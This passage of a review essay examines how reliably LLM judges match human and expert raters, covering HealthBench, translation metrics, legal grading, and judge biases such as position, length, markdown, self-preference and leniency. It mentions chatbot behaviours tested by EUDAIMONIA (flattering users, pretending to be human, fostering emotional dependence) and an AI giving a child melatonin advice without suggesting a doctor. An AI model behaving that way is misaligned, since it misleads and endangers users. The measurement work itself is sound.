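Nakamura and colleagues describe humans and LLMs as "observationally equivalent" and argue that their results leave little reason to prefer careful human coders on quality alone. This conclusion goes further than the evidence supports.

First, the human standard was fairly low. The three coders had no joint training, no pilot round and no discussion of difficult cases. The researchers skipped these steps because they would have given the coders information that the LLMs lacked, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. The coders also knew what the study was testing. However, they disagreed with the labels from three of the original studies no more than they disagreed with each other, which is some evidence that they weren't unusual.

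The small samples add uncertainty, especially when few texts belong to a category. Suppose two people each label 5 of 100 texts "yes", and 3 of those texts are the same. Their alpha is 0.58. If one person changes a "yes" that the other didn't share to "no", alpha rises to 0.65. The study also calls the levels of agreement "comparable" without setting in advance how large a gap would be acceptable, which a formal replacement test would do.

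Second, raters who agree with people equally often can make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose two people and an LLM are each right on 85% of yes-or-no items. The people make random mistakes, while the LLM gets the same 15% wrong every time, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. Any two of the three raters then agree on 74.5% of items, so agreement rates don't show this difference. But a majority vote of three such people would be right 94% of the time, while a majority vote of three runs of the LLM would still be right only 85% of the time.

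The figures from *AlpacaEval* show a similar contrast. Taking the most common of four GPT-4 verdicts raised its agreement with the human majority only from 69.2% to 71.6%. A single crowd worker agreed with the majority 65.7% of the time. Taking the majority of four new workers would raise that to about 72% if workers made independent errors and all the pairs were equally hard. The gain would be smaller if some pairs had no clear winner. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority more often than one worker did, but it may have done no better than a group of four.

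The kind of mistake also affects the conclusions researchers draw from the labels. Random mistakes usually make it harder to detect a difference between two groups, such as the speeches of two parties. A model that consistently mislabels one party's speeches because of their style could make the parties appear to differ when they don't.

The texts that divide people also tend to divide LLMs, which is good evidence that much of the disagreement comes from the texts and codebooks. But it doesn't show that LLMs resolve hard cases as people would. If people split evenly on borderline texts, a model that labelled all of them "yes" would agree with each person half the time, as often as people agree with each other. Yet it would find the concept in those texts twice as often as people do.

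### Judging the behaviour of AI models

Many LLM judges assess how other models behave, which often requires judging tone. *EUDAIMONIA* tests chatbots for behaviours such as flattering users, pretending to be human and encouraging emotional dependence. In the first check, the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with human raters almost as well as another person would, but the check covered only 90 replies, too few to show how well the judge did on each kind of behaviour.

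A second check used 180 replies, 20 for each of nine kinds of behaviour. Two people rated each reply, and the check also included two LLM judges from other companies. The table shows agreement (kappa) between two human raters and between each judge and the human raters.

| Behaviour | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing a personal life | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
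| Expressing emotions | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Imitating casual human speech | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Flattering the user | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Prolonging the conversation | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| All nine behaviours | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

Claude was close to the human level overall, but it was much worse than people at recognising flattery and somewhat better at recognising expressions of emotion. Each row covers only 20 replies, so small differences mean little. The flattery result is more convincing because all three judges did much worse than the people.

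GPT-5.4's low scores show that a good result for one judge doesn't transfer to another, even when both are strong models using the same instructions. GPT-5.4 flagged 79% of replies for prolonging the conversation, while Claude flagged 49%. The developers had revised the instructions until Claude's verdicts matched their reading of each rule, which probably helped Claude. The human raters were also members of the research group, so they may have shared that reading more than outsiders would.

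These disagreements had little effect on how the chatbots ranked. Different judges' rankings correlated at 0.96 or higher, although GPT-5.4 reported more violations than Claude for every chatbot. The judges were therefore more reliable for comparing chatbots than for estimating how often each one breaks the rules.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of equal agreement hiding a weakness. It studies what models do when a user disputes an answer. A judge, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled four aspects of each reply. An expert labelled 320 of the replies with the same codebook, and a second expert labelled 100 of the same replies. Average kappa was 0.67 between the judge and the first expert, and 0.58 between the two experts.

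The judge seemed to do about as well as a person even on the hardest aspect, which was whether the model had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and the expert and 0.54 between the two experts. The paper infers that much of the difficulty comes from the distinctions themselves.

But on replies that the two experts labeled the same way, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. Another competent rater should do better than usual when two experts agree, and on the other three aspects the judge matched them in such cases at least 84% of the time. When the researchers merged the four options into keeping or dropping the claim, its match rate rose to 85.2%. The judge usually agreed with the experts on whether a model had given up its claim, but it seems to have used a different threshold for when a claim had been softened rather than kept.

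### Predicting what most people think

In all of these studies, researchers ask the judge for its own rating and then check whether people agree. They can instead ask a model to predict how people would answer. Models have made these predictions more accurately than nearly everyone, but the comparison is less fair than it looks.

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested models on estimating the average human rating of 555 scenarios. Each scenario paired one of 37 behaviours with one of 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. To get the human ratings, 555 people in the US each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), which gave about 40 ratings per scenario.

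GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average human rating than those of any of the 555 people. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of them, GPT-5 better than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%. The models still made some large errors. For example, GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.7, while people rated it 6.4 on average. The models' errors were also correlated, so combining the models wouldn't remove all of the errors.

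The people in this study weren't trying to predict the average. Suppose half rate a behaviour 2 and half rate it 8, so the average is 5. A model that answers 5 has no error, while every person is off by 3 points, even those who knew exactly how opinion was divided. The models could also use decimals, but this mattered little. GPT-4.5 still beat 553 people when the researchers rounded its estimates.

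Strimling and colleagues recognise that the tasks differ, but they defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are reporting a shared norm as they perceive it, not a personal preference. This argument is partly convincing for behaviour in church or at a job interview. It would be much less convincing for the quality of a poem, where a rater may knowingly hold an unpopular opinion. Even for norms, the study shows that models are good at estimating an average, but not how well people would do if they tried to estimate it too.

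In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked people and models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 statements and whether they thought most other people would. Each of the 2,046 people rated 50 statements, and each of the 35 models rated all 4,407. The researchers scored how often a rater's own view matched the majority's and how often the rater correctly predicted the majority view, then took the geometric mean of the two scores.

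On this combined score, 25 of the 35 models fell below the median person. The best, Mixtral 8x22B, did better than 64.5% of people. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. The fairer comparison may not be the only reason these results are weaker than those in the study of social norms, because the statements, the scoring and most of the models also differed.

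On average, a model's answers to the two questions differed about 10% of the time, mostly for sayings such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up." Claude 3 Opus disagreed with that statement but correctly predicted that most people would agree with it (12 of 21 did). A developer who wants a judge to track majority opinion should therefore explicitly ask it to predict what most people think, and check those predictions separately from the model's own ratings.

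LLMs can also be asked to predict what people believe the majority thinks, which can differ from what the majority really thinks. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) tested how well four models predict people's beliefs, in different countries, about how willing others are to contribute to climate action. A model that predicts these beliefs accurately also reproduces people's misperceptions, so it could still be wrong about how many people would contribute.

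## Do LLM judges agree with experts as well as experts agree with one another?

In medicine, LLM judges agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another, at least when they check answers against written criteria. Agreement is weaker when judges assess an answer's safety without such criteria, or grade legal reasoning that models can't do well themselves. Experts disagree with each other a great deal, so a judge's agreement score means little without an expert baseline measured the same way.

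### HealthBench

The largest comparison uses HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians wrote criteria for models' answers to health questions, such as whether an answer tells a user with severe chest pain to call an ambulance. They gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. An LLM judge reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and decides whether the answer meets the criterion. A model's score for a conversation is the sum of the points for the criteria its answer met, divided by the highest possible total.

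To check the judge, OpenAI had physicians make the same decision for 34 general criteria. They made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. About 94% of the cases had two physicians, and the rest had up to five. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* reports that the original judge, GPT-4.1, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' labels. Macro F1 among the physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation.

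Raw agreement would be nearly useless here because 77% of the physicians' labels were "met". A judge that always answered "met" would match the labels about as often as two physicians agree with each other (77.5%), but its macro F1 would be only 0.44.

### Why the physicians disagree

Differences in how strict physicians are explain little of their disagreement. In their reanalysis, Borgohain and Mariathas split the variation in the labels into three parts. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of it, the criterion explained 15.8%, and neither explained the remaining 81.8%. They also removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual rating patterns, which lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Choosing different physicians or training them to be equally strict would therefore do little to reduce disagreement.

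Medical specialty didn't explain much either, since no two of the 26 specialties differed significantly in how often physicians disagreed. Disagreement was most clearly related to missing information. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. The rate was about the same, 13.4%, when the medical question itself had no settled answer. Clearer conversations could therefore reduce disagreement, though ambiguous or missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

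Most of the disagreement is still unexplained. Physicians may see a case differently, or they may make slips they wouldn't repeat the next day. HealthBench can't separate these causes because no physician judged the same case twice. Slips could be common. In a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

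### How high can a judge score?

The physicians' disagreement limits how often any judge can agree with them, since no verdict can match two opposite labels. The limit depends on what causes the disagreement. We can estimate it under two extreme assumptions about the cause by treating every HealthBench case as if two physicians had judged it.

If every case has one right answer and physicians disagree only because of random errors, each physician must be wrong on about 13% of cases for two of them to disagree on 22.5% (2 × 0.13 × 0.87 ≈ 0.225). A perfect judge would then match about 87% of the physicians' labels.

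Now suppose that physicians never make mistakes, but 45% of cases are so ambiguous that each physician is equally likely to choose either answer. Two physicians would disagree on half of these, which is again 22.5% of all cases. Even the best judge could match only half the labels on the ambiguous cases, so it would match 77.5% of labels overall.

| Rater | Match with one physician's label | Macro F1 |
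|---|---|---|
| Another physician | 77.5% | 0.68 |
| Perfect judge, if all disagreement comes from slips | 87% | 0.78 |
| Best judge, if all disagreement comes from open cases | 77.5% | 0.75 |
| Judge that always answers "met" | 77% | 0.44 |

The judge in the third row reaches 0.75 by answering "not met" on every open case. This stricter answer raises its score because macro F1 gives the rarer class the same weight as the more common one, even though the judge matches no more labels this way than another physician would.

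GPT-4.1's 0.709 should be compared with the best possible scores in these examples, 0.75 and 0.78, rather than with 1. Borgohain and Mariathas are therefore probably right that the score mostly reflects disagreement among physicians. A better judge might still score several hundredths higher, and having physicians judge the same cases twice would help to show how much higher.

### Regrading HealthBench with other models

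*MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) tested a much smaller judge, Google's open model Gemma-4-31B, on the same 29,511 cases. It reached a macro F1 of 0.698 (95% confidence interval 0.692 to 0.705), while the physicians scored 0.672. The comparison is fair because the researchers scored the judge against each physician's label, and each physician against the labels of the others who had judged the same case. The physicians' score is close to the 0.68 expected from the calculation above.

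Gemma-4-31B matched a typical physician's labels slightly better than another physician did. GPT-4.1 did about as well, but the two judges are not interchangeable. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used Gemma-4-31B to grade answers from the model gpt-oss-120b, the model scored 6.9 points higher on HealthBench than OpenAI had reported with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and 11.6 points higher on the hardest conversations. With a third judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, its scores were 16.3 points above OpenAI's overall and 27.4 points above on the hardest conversations.

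The researchers ran gpt-oss-120b themselves, so the answers differed from OpenAI's, but they argue convincingly that most of the gap in scores comes from the judge. Their run scored higher than OpenAI's, even though theirs used the lowest reasoning setting and OpenAI's used the highest.

The physicians' labels couldn't have revealed this problem, because they cover only the 34 general criteria. Gemma-4-31B was stricter than GPT-4.1 on those criteria but more lenient on the rest of the benchmark, which consists of criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations. Good agreement on one set of criteria is therefore weak evidence of how strict a judge will be on another.

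Judges can differ a lot in strictness, even on criteria that physicians have labelled. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five judges on 6,853 labelled cases. GPT-5 marked criteria as met nearly 19 percentage points less often than the physicians did, while the largest open models were too lenient. The paper recommends reporting agreement separately for criteria that physicians marked as met and as not met, because a lenient judge agrees with physicians almost perfectly on the first group but poorly on the second.

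### The Japanese version

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medical practice. Two physicians judged whether an answer to each conversation met its criteria, and a group that included physicians settled their disagreements. This produced 997 reference labels, about half of them "met".

Hisada and colleagues point out that all nine LLM judges agreed with these labels more closely (0.795 to 0.851) than the two physicians agreed with each other (0.756). But the comparison favours the judges, because it scores them against settled labels and the physicians against each other's unsettled ones.

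The two physicians agreed on 75.6% of items, which allows a rough correction. If they were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each was right about 86% of the time (0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76). A judge as good as a physician would then score about 0.86 against correct labels, so the best judges were roughly level with a physician and the worst were clearly below. The physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the settled labels, but these scores are somewhat too high because the physicians' votes helped decide the labels.

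On 412 of the original English cases, which came from 52 of the same conversations, the judges scored 0.667 to 0.674 and the physicians scored 0.728. This contradicts the result for Gemma-4-31B on the full set. The full set is about 70 times larger and deserves more weight, but the result on the smaller set suggests that judges may do worse than physicians on some kinds of conversation.

A similar mismatch affects a result that Borgohain and Mariathas cite from MedHELM, a collection of medical tests. The intraclass correlation was 0.47 between a jury of LLM judges and clinicians, and 0.43 among clinicians. The jury's combined scores contain less random error than a single clinician's, so this comparison also favours the judges.

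How well experts agree with one another also depends on which model's answers they grade. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two separate groups of physicians checked answers from 23 model runs against the same criteria. For the three models on which the groups agreed best, macro F1 between the groups fell below 0.6 on 5–7% of cases. For Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, it fell below 0.6 on more than 28%. A judge could therefore seem to match experts on one model's answers and fall short on another's simply because the experts agreed with one another more on the second.

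### Machine translation

Researchers have long compared automatic ratings of translations with expert ratings, but they rarely scored the experts in the same way. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) did so in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* They used translations from the yearly Conference on Machine Translation and from a related 2020 dataset, all of which several groups of people had rated. They took one group's ratings as the reference, then ranked the other groups and the automatic metrics by how closely they matched those ratings.

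The reference ratings used MQM, a detailed method in which experienced raters mark every error in a translation and record its type and severity. The translation's score depends on the penalties for these errors. Some of the other groups also used MQM, while others used simpler scales. The researchers made sure no one belonged to two groups, since overlap would have inflated the human scores.

They used two measures. The system-level measure, soft pairwise accuracy, tests whether a rater ranks translation systems in the same order as the reference and with similar confidence. For each pair of systems, it compares the p-values for the hypothesis that one system is better:

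soft pairwise accuracy = average of (1 − |p(reference) − p(rater)|)

If a pair of systems has a p-value of 0.02 under the reference ratings and 0.10 under the rater's, the pair contributes 0.92. For two translations of the same text, the translation-level measure checks whether the reference ratings and the rater's ratings favor the same translation or are both tied.

In the 2020 data, people clearly did better than the metrics. For English–German, the best human group had a system-level score of 96.5%, compared with 86.8% for the best metric. By 2023 this lead had mostly disappeared, as the table shows.

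| Rater, 2023 data | English–German, systems | English–German, translations | Chinese–English, systems | Chinese–English, translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM (prompted LLM) | 94.5% | 58.5% | 93.2% | 52.8% |
| XCOMET-Ensemble (trained metric) | 92.2% | 61.0% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| MetricX-23-QE-XXL (trained metric) | 92.1% | 62.5% | 88.3% | 53.3% |
| People using MQM, group 2 | 93.2% | 57.7% | 95.2% | 52.9% |
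| People using MQM, group 3 | 93.5% | 58.4% | 95.5% | 51.7% |
| People using MQM, group 4 | 88.9% | 46.7% | – | – |
| People using a 0–100 scale | 91.2% | 46.8% | 86.3% | 39.4% |

GEMBA-MQM is the only metric in the table that is an LLM judge in the sense used here. The other two are neural networks trained to predict translation quality. At the system level, GEMBA-MQM was statistically tied with the two best human groups for both language pairs. On individual translations, the trained metrics scored higher than most of the human groups. In the 2024 English–Spanish data, another LLM judge and a trained metric beat the only human group both at the system level and on individual translations, but that group used a simpler method than the reference.

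Proietti and colleagues caution against concluding that automatic ratings are as good as human ones, and they give several good reasons. The translation-level measure favours raters who can give any score in a range, as most metrics do, over people who choose from a limited set. This could explain why people do so much worse on that measure than on the other. The English–German data for 2023 had only 145 source texts with ratings from every group, and some of the human ratings may have been poor. Most human groups in that data were statistically no better than the word-counting measure BLEU.

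The texts may also have been too easy for the translation systems, which would leave only small differences in fluency between their translations. In 2024, a metric that assesses only fluency ranked level with the human group, even though it can't detect a fluent sentence that means something different from the original. The test therefore probably contained few errors of that kind, which makes it a poor measure of whether a judge would catch them.

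The most serious problem is that the reference ratings are one group's opinion. A metric may score well because it measures translation quality or because it reproduces those raters' habits. Proietti and colleagues note that other researchers reached exceptionally high agreement by optimising a metric to match those raters. Harder texts and several independent ratings per translation would make these two explanations easier to tell apart.

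### Where judges fall short

For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and generated two answers to each. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer in their own field, and LLM judges chose between the same pairs. Both groups also compared the answers on narrower points such as accuracy, clarity and how well the advice fitted the individual.

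The judges agreed with the dietitians' overall preference 68% of the time and with the psychologists' 64% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50%, so this is weak agreement. But the judges weren't necessarily much worse than another expert would be, because experts may also disagree about which of two reasonable answers is better. If two dietitians agreed on 70% of pairs, a judge at 68% would be close to the human level. The study is small and its models are old, so it doesn't show how current judges would do.

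In a newer test by Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, clinicians compared pairs of answers to short, deliberately tricky patient cases and said which they preferred overall and on five narrower points. The researchers kept 576 pairs on which all the clinicians had the same overall preference. Gemma-4-31B agreed with that preference 76.4% of the time, counting ties. This score can't be fairly compared with the clinicians' agreement with one another, because the researchers selected the pairs for perfect agreement. The clinicians could still disagree on the narrower points, so the model can be compared with them there.

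| What they compared | Kappa, judge and one clinician | Kappa, two clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Medical soundness | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Safety | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Fit with the clinical setting | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Appropriate confidence | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Clarity and completeness | 0.42 | 0.45 |

The judge agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another on three of the five points, but clearly less well on safety and on fit with the setting. The paper describes the judge's agreement on safety as close to that between clinicians (0.311 against 0.306), but the judge's figure covers only pairs on which the clinicians agreed about safety, which are easier. Against individual clinicians, the judge's kappa on safety was 0.20. Clinicians also agreed with one another least on safety, so there may be no clear standard for a judge to learn.

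LLM judges have also had mixed results in law. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) examined passages that software had picked out to explain its predictions about cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Several open LLMs judged whether the passages were enough to support the predictions. At best, their kappa with a legal expert was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. The comparison used only 30 documents and one expert, so these estimates are too uncertain to show how the LLMs' agreement with the expert compares with a second lawyer's.

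### Explicit criteria

LLM judges do best when experts have already broken the question down. The clearest example is Med Evidence Bench, from *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Physicians divided each expected answer into small criteria that can be checked one at a time, and linked every criterion containing a medical claim to a passage in a guideline or other source.

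Three physicians who hadn't written the criteria judged whether answers to 159 laboratory cases met 1,296 of them. The LLM judge's macro F1 against their majority verdict was 0.930. The physicians averaged 0.904 when each was scored against the other two, with a fourth settling disagreements. The judge and the physicians were therefore both scored against up to three opinions, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

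These scores are much higher than those on HealthBench, for both the physicians and the judge. Precise criteria probably explain part of the difference, because they leave less room for interpretation. However, the answers all came from one model, and *ClinConsensus* found that agreement can depend on which model's answers the raters see.

The judge also didn't outscore the physicians on every task. For detecting critical errors, it scored 0.906 and the physicians scored 0.930. Both scored lowest on judging whether an answer had applied medical evidence correctly to the patient, with 0.848 for the judge and 0.801 for the physicians. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating that difference as a real advantage for the judge, because even the physicians often disagreed about what counted as correct.

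Agreement on whether an answer meets a criterion doesn't show that the criterion is right. In one of the conversations that Hisada and colleagues adapted, a user has severe chest pain. The translated criterion still required the answer to give a Brazilian emergency number. None of 54 answers met it, although most correctly told the user to call 119, the Japanese number. After physicians corrected the criterion, 48 of the same 54 answers met it. A judge that applied the uncorrected criterion perfectly would have marked good medical advice as a failure.

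### Reference answers and the judge's own knowledge

A reference answer can replace some of the knowledge a judge would otherwise need. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on legislation, an LLM judge and two of the paper's authors checked GPT-4o's answers. The two authors had no specialised legal training, but with the official answers and the relevant legal documents, they agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88.

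The judge agreed with the human verdict on 88.3% of answers (a kappa of about 0.74), which is good, but a second person did better. The judge was too strict on 10.8% of all answers, for example when an answer was correct but less detailed than the reference answer, and too lenient on only 0.9%. As a result, it rejected 15% of the answers that people had accepted. A reference answer therefore makes judging easier, but the judge still has to identify which details matter.

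Without a reference answer, an LLM judge has to rely on its own knowledge and can make the same mistakes as the answer it is grading. This is why GPT-4 accepted a wrong count of integers in the MT-Bench study. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a harder case, the qualifying exam for the Polish body that hears appeals about public contracts. The models averaged below 40% for the substance of their answers. When another LLM graded those answers, its grades differed substantially from the human examiners'.

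The examiners noticed that some of the best models' answers looked like professional legal documents, even when the reasoning was poor. A judge that can't follow the legal argument may have to rely mostly on that appearance. The study covers one exam in one country, which is far too little evidence for the claim in its title, but it is a plausible example of a judge being asked to grade work it couldn't do.

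Judges can also miss factual errors when they have nothing to check an answer against. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used two LLM judges to look for mistakes in medical training data, and the judges found only 3 of 6 factual errors and 1 of 4 invented claims. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that reading an answer critically is harder for a judge than checking whether it mentions something on a list.

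More capable models aren't always better judges, though. In the Japanese study, GPT-6.1-Sol, the strictest of the nine judges, had the lowest score (0.795), while Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on a single graphics card, had the highest (0.851). In the test of clinicians' preferences, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the clinicians on 65.5% of pairs, compared with 76.4% for Gemma-4-31B. Once a judge is capable enough to interpret the answer and the criterion, its score seems to depend more on whether its threshold for "met" matches the experts' than on further capability. A developer can check the threshold with a few hundred expert labels, as long as they include enough answers that the experts rejected.

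## What systematic errors do LLM judges make, and do panels of judges remove them?

LLM judges make four main kinds of systematic error. They may favour an answer because of its position, because of its length or formatting, or because a similar model wrote it, and they often accept wrong answers. A panel of judges reduces the random error in individual verdicts, but it reduces systematic errors much less because different models tend to make the same ones.

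Researchers can isolate an error by changing one feature of an answer while keeping its quality the same. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges in this way: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. For each feature, Soumik built at least 50 pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie, then calculated a bias score:

bias = share of pairs in which the judge chose the answer with the feature − share in which it chose the other answer

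A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the judge always chose the answer with the feature. A judge that chose the answer with the feature in 70% of pairs and the other in 30% would score 0.40.

### The order of the answers

Position bias, whose cause isn't well understood, used to be very large. In *Language Model Council* (2024), 20 models judged one another's answers on highly subjective tasks. The average judge chose whichever answer came first in 30% of comparisons and whichever came second in 21%, so the order decided about half of its verdicts.

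The order in which a judge sees two answers affects its verdict most when the answers differ but are hard to rank. Norman and colleagues found that swapping real answers still changed many verdicts in 2026, especially on a harder benchmark. Soumik measured position bias by showing each judge the same answer twice, found that no judge scored above 0.04, and concluded that position bias is now negligible. That conclusion is too strong, because a judge can easily see that two identical answers are a tie.

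The usual remedy for position bias, as in the MT-Bench study, is to judge each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench by 4.7 percentage points, although the increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Swapping can only turn a verdict into a tie, so apart from random variation between runs, the whole gain must come from pairs that people had also called a tie. Swapping reveals verdicts that depend on the order of the answers, but it doesn't help the judge find the better answer, and it doubles the cost.

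Order can influence people too. But people remember a pair they have already read, so randomising the order across raters is more practical than asking each person twice.

### Length and formatting

Developers train models partly on people's choices between answers, and people often choose the longer, tidier one. A model may therefore learn to treat length and formatting as signs of quality and overrate answers that are needlessly long.

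In Soumik's length test, one answer in each pair was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In the formatting test, both answers had the same content, but one used markdown such as headings, bold text and bullet points, and the other was plain prose.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
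| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Three judges favoured longer answers. With only 50 pairs, the small negative scores for Claude and GPT-4o may be due to chance. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, and the judges chose the complete answer 88–100% of the time. They could therefore recognise missing content, but three of them also seemed to reward padding, assuming the expansions added nothing useful, which is hard to guarantee when an answer nearly triples in length.

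Norman and colleagues found almost no link between the length of answers and judges' verdicts, but they compared real answers, which differ in many ways besides length. A judge may still favor padded answers, even if that bias rarely determines which of two real answers it picks.

Every judge except Llama 3.3 70B favored markdown more strongly than it favored length. This preference could be reasonable if markdown made the answers easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and four other judges chose it 73–97% of the time. The sample is small, but a gap of up to 40 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

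People have similar weaknesses. On *AlpacaEval*, always choosing the longer answer matched the human majority 62% of the time. This doesn't prove that people reward length for its own sake, since longer answers may also contain more. The same caution applies to LLM judges tested on real answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that an answer's assertiveness also distorts how many factual errors people notice in it. A judge that closely matches human ratings may have learned these habits too.

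One remedy combines a detailed scoring guide, step-by-step reasoning and swapping the order of the answers. It raised agreement with human votes by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reached 71.0%, the highest in the study. Some of this gain probably comes from the extra ties, and better agreement on MT-Bench doesn't show that the remedy removes the preference for markdown.

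Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google recommends having separate judges each score one criterion, such as accuracy or tone, so that polished writing is less likely to raise the accuracy score. Developers can also strip formatting before judging or adjust final scores for length. Both methods remove some useful information, because a table may be clearer than a paragraph and a longer answer may be more complete.

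### A judge's own answers

A judge may prefer its own model's answers because they are better, so true self-preference is only the excess over what their quality justifies. Suppose a judge chooses its own model's answers in 65% of comparisons. If experts choose them in 60% of the same comparisons, the excess is five percentage points. If experts choose them in 45%, it is 20 points. One possible cause is familiarity, since a language model assigns a high probability to text that resembles its own and may rate that text higher as a result.

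Soumik first tested self-preference on 50 pairs, each with one answer from Gemini and one from Claude. The judges' preferences varied and didn't consistently follow their own model family. These pairs contained no answers from the GPT or Llama families, but Soumik later added 100 pairs that cover every judge's family. Neither set can separate self-preference from quality, because one model may have answered better.

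*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), which examines models that assess the risk of doing business with merchants, takes the other judges' average score as the measure of quality and subtracts it from the score that a judge gives itself. As in a leave-one-out comparison of human raters, the average excludes the judge's own score because including it would understate the bias. If one of five judges gives itself 10 points too many, including its score would raise the average by 2 points and reduce the measured bias to 8.

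This method depends on the other judges being right, because it measures a judge's bias towards its own answers by comparing its ratings with theirs. If they all share its liking for its own style, the comparison will miss that bias. A judge can also look biased for correctly rating its own good answer highly when the others miss the answer's merits. Human ratings or questions with known answers are a better standard. Without them, the evidence doesn't support a single figure for how strongly current models prefer their own answers.

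Using a judge from a different company removes the direct conflict of interest, but it doesn't guarantee independence, because models from different companies can favor similar answers.

### Passing wrong answers

Leniency may do more harm than the other errors, because it affects the cases a judge is most needed to catch. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured leniency in 14 LLM judges, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Language models had written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each judge decided whether each piece of feedback was valid. Experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models.

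Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%).

Overall accuracy hides this weakness because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback is right on 91% of items, slightly less than the 92.5% it would get by accepting everything. Leniency also makes good and bad models look more alike. If 93% of one model's feedback is valid and 80% of another's is, this judge will accept about 94.5% of the first model's feedback and 92% of the second's, so a gap of 13 points shrinks to less than three.

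One likely reason for leniency is that a judge has to find a specific flaw to reject an answer, while a fluent answer gives it many reasons to accept. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues had judges check answers against one rule at a time and against a whole set of rules. Judges were almost always more lenient with the full set, and their inconsistency grew with the number of rules. In one case, an AI told a user to give melatonin to a 10-year-old for a few weeks without suggesting asking a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 said that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw the rule within OpenAI's full set of guidelines. Further training and clearer rules helped, but prompts that asked for structured reasoning didn't reliably help.

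Human raters can be lenient too. Crowd workers in *SummEval* gave a fairly good score to the claim that a fall "was caught on a manhole cover". Some LLM judges are too strict. In *MAM-AI*, GPT-5 marked medical criteria as met far less often than physicians did. Developers therefore need to measure both leniency and strictness for each judge and task.

### Forbidden actions on tau2-bench

The benchmark tau2-bench tests AI agents that serve simulated airline and shop customers by reading and changing a database. Its own check, native scoring, compares the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key. A company that deploys such an agent usually has no answer key, so it may ask an LLM judge to read the conversation instead. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested whether the judge is a good substitute for native scoring.

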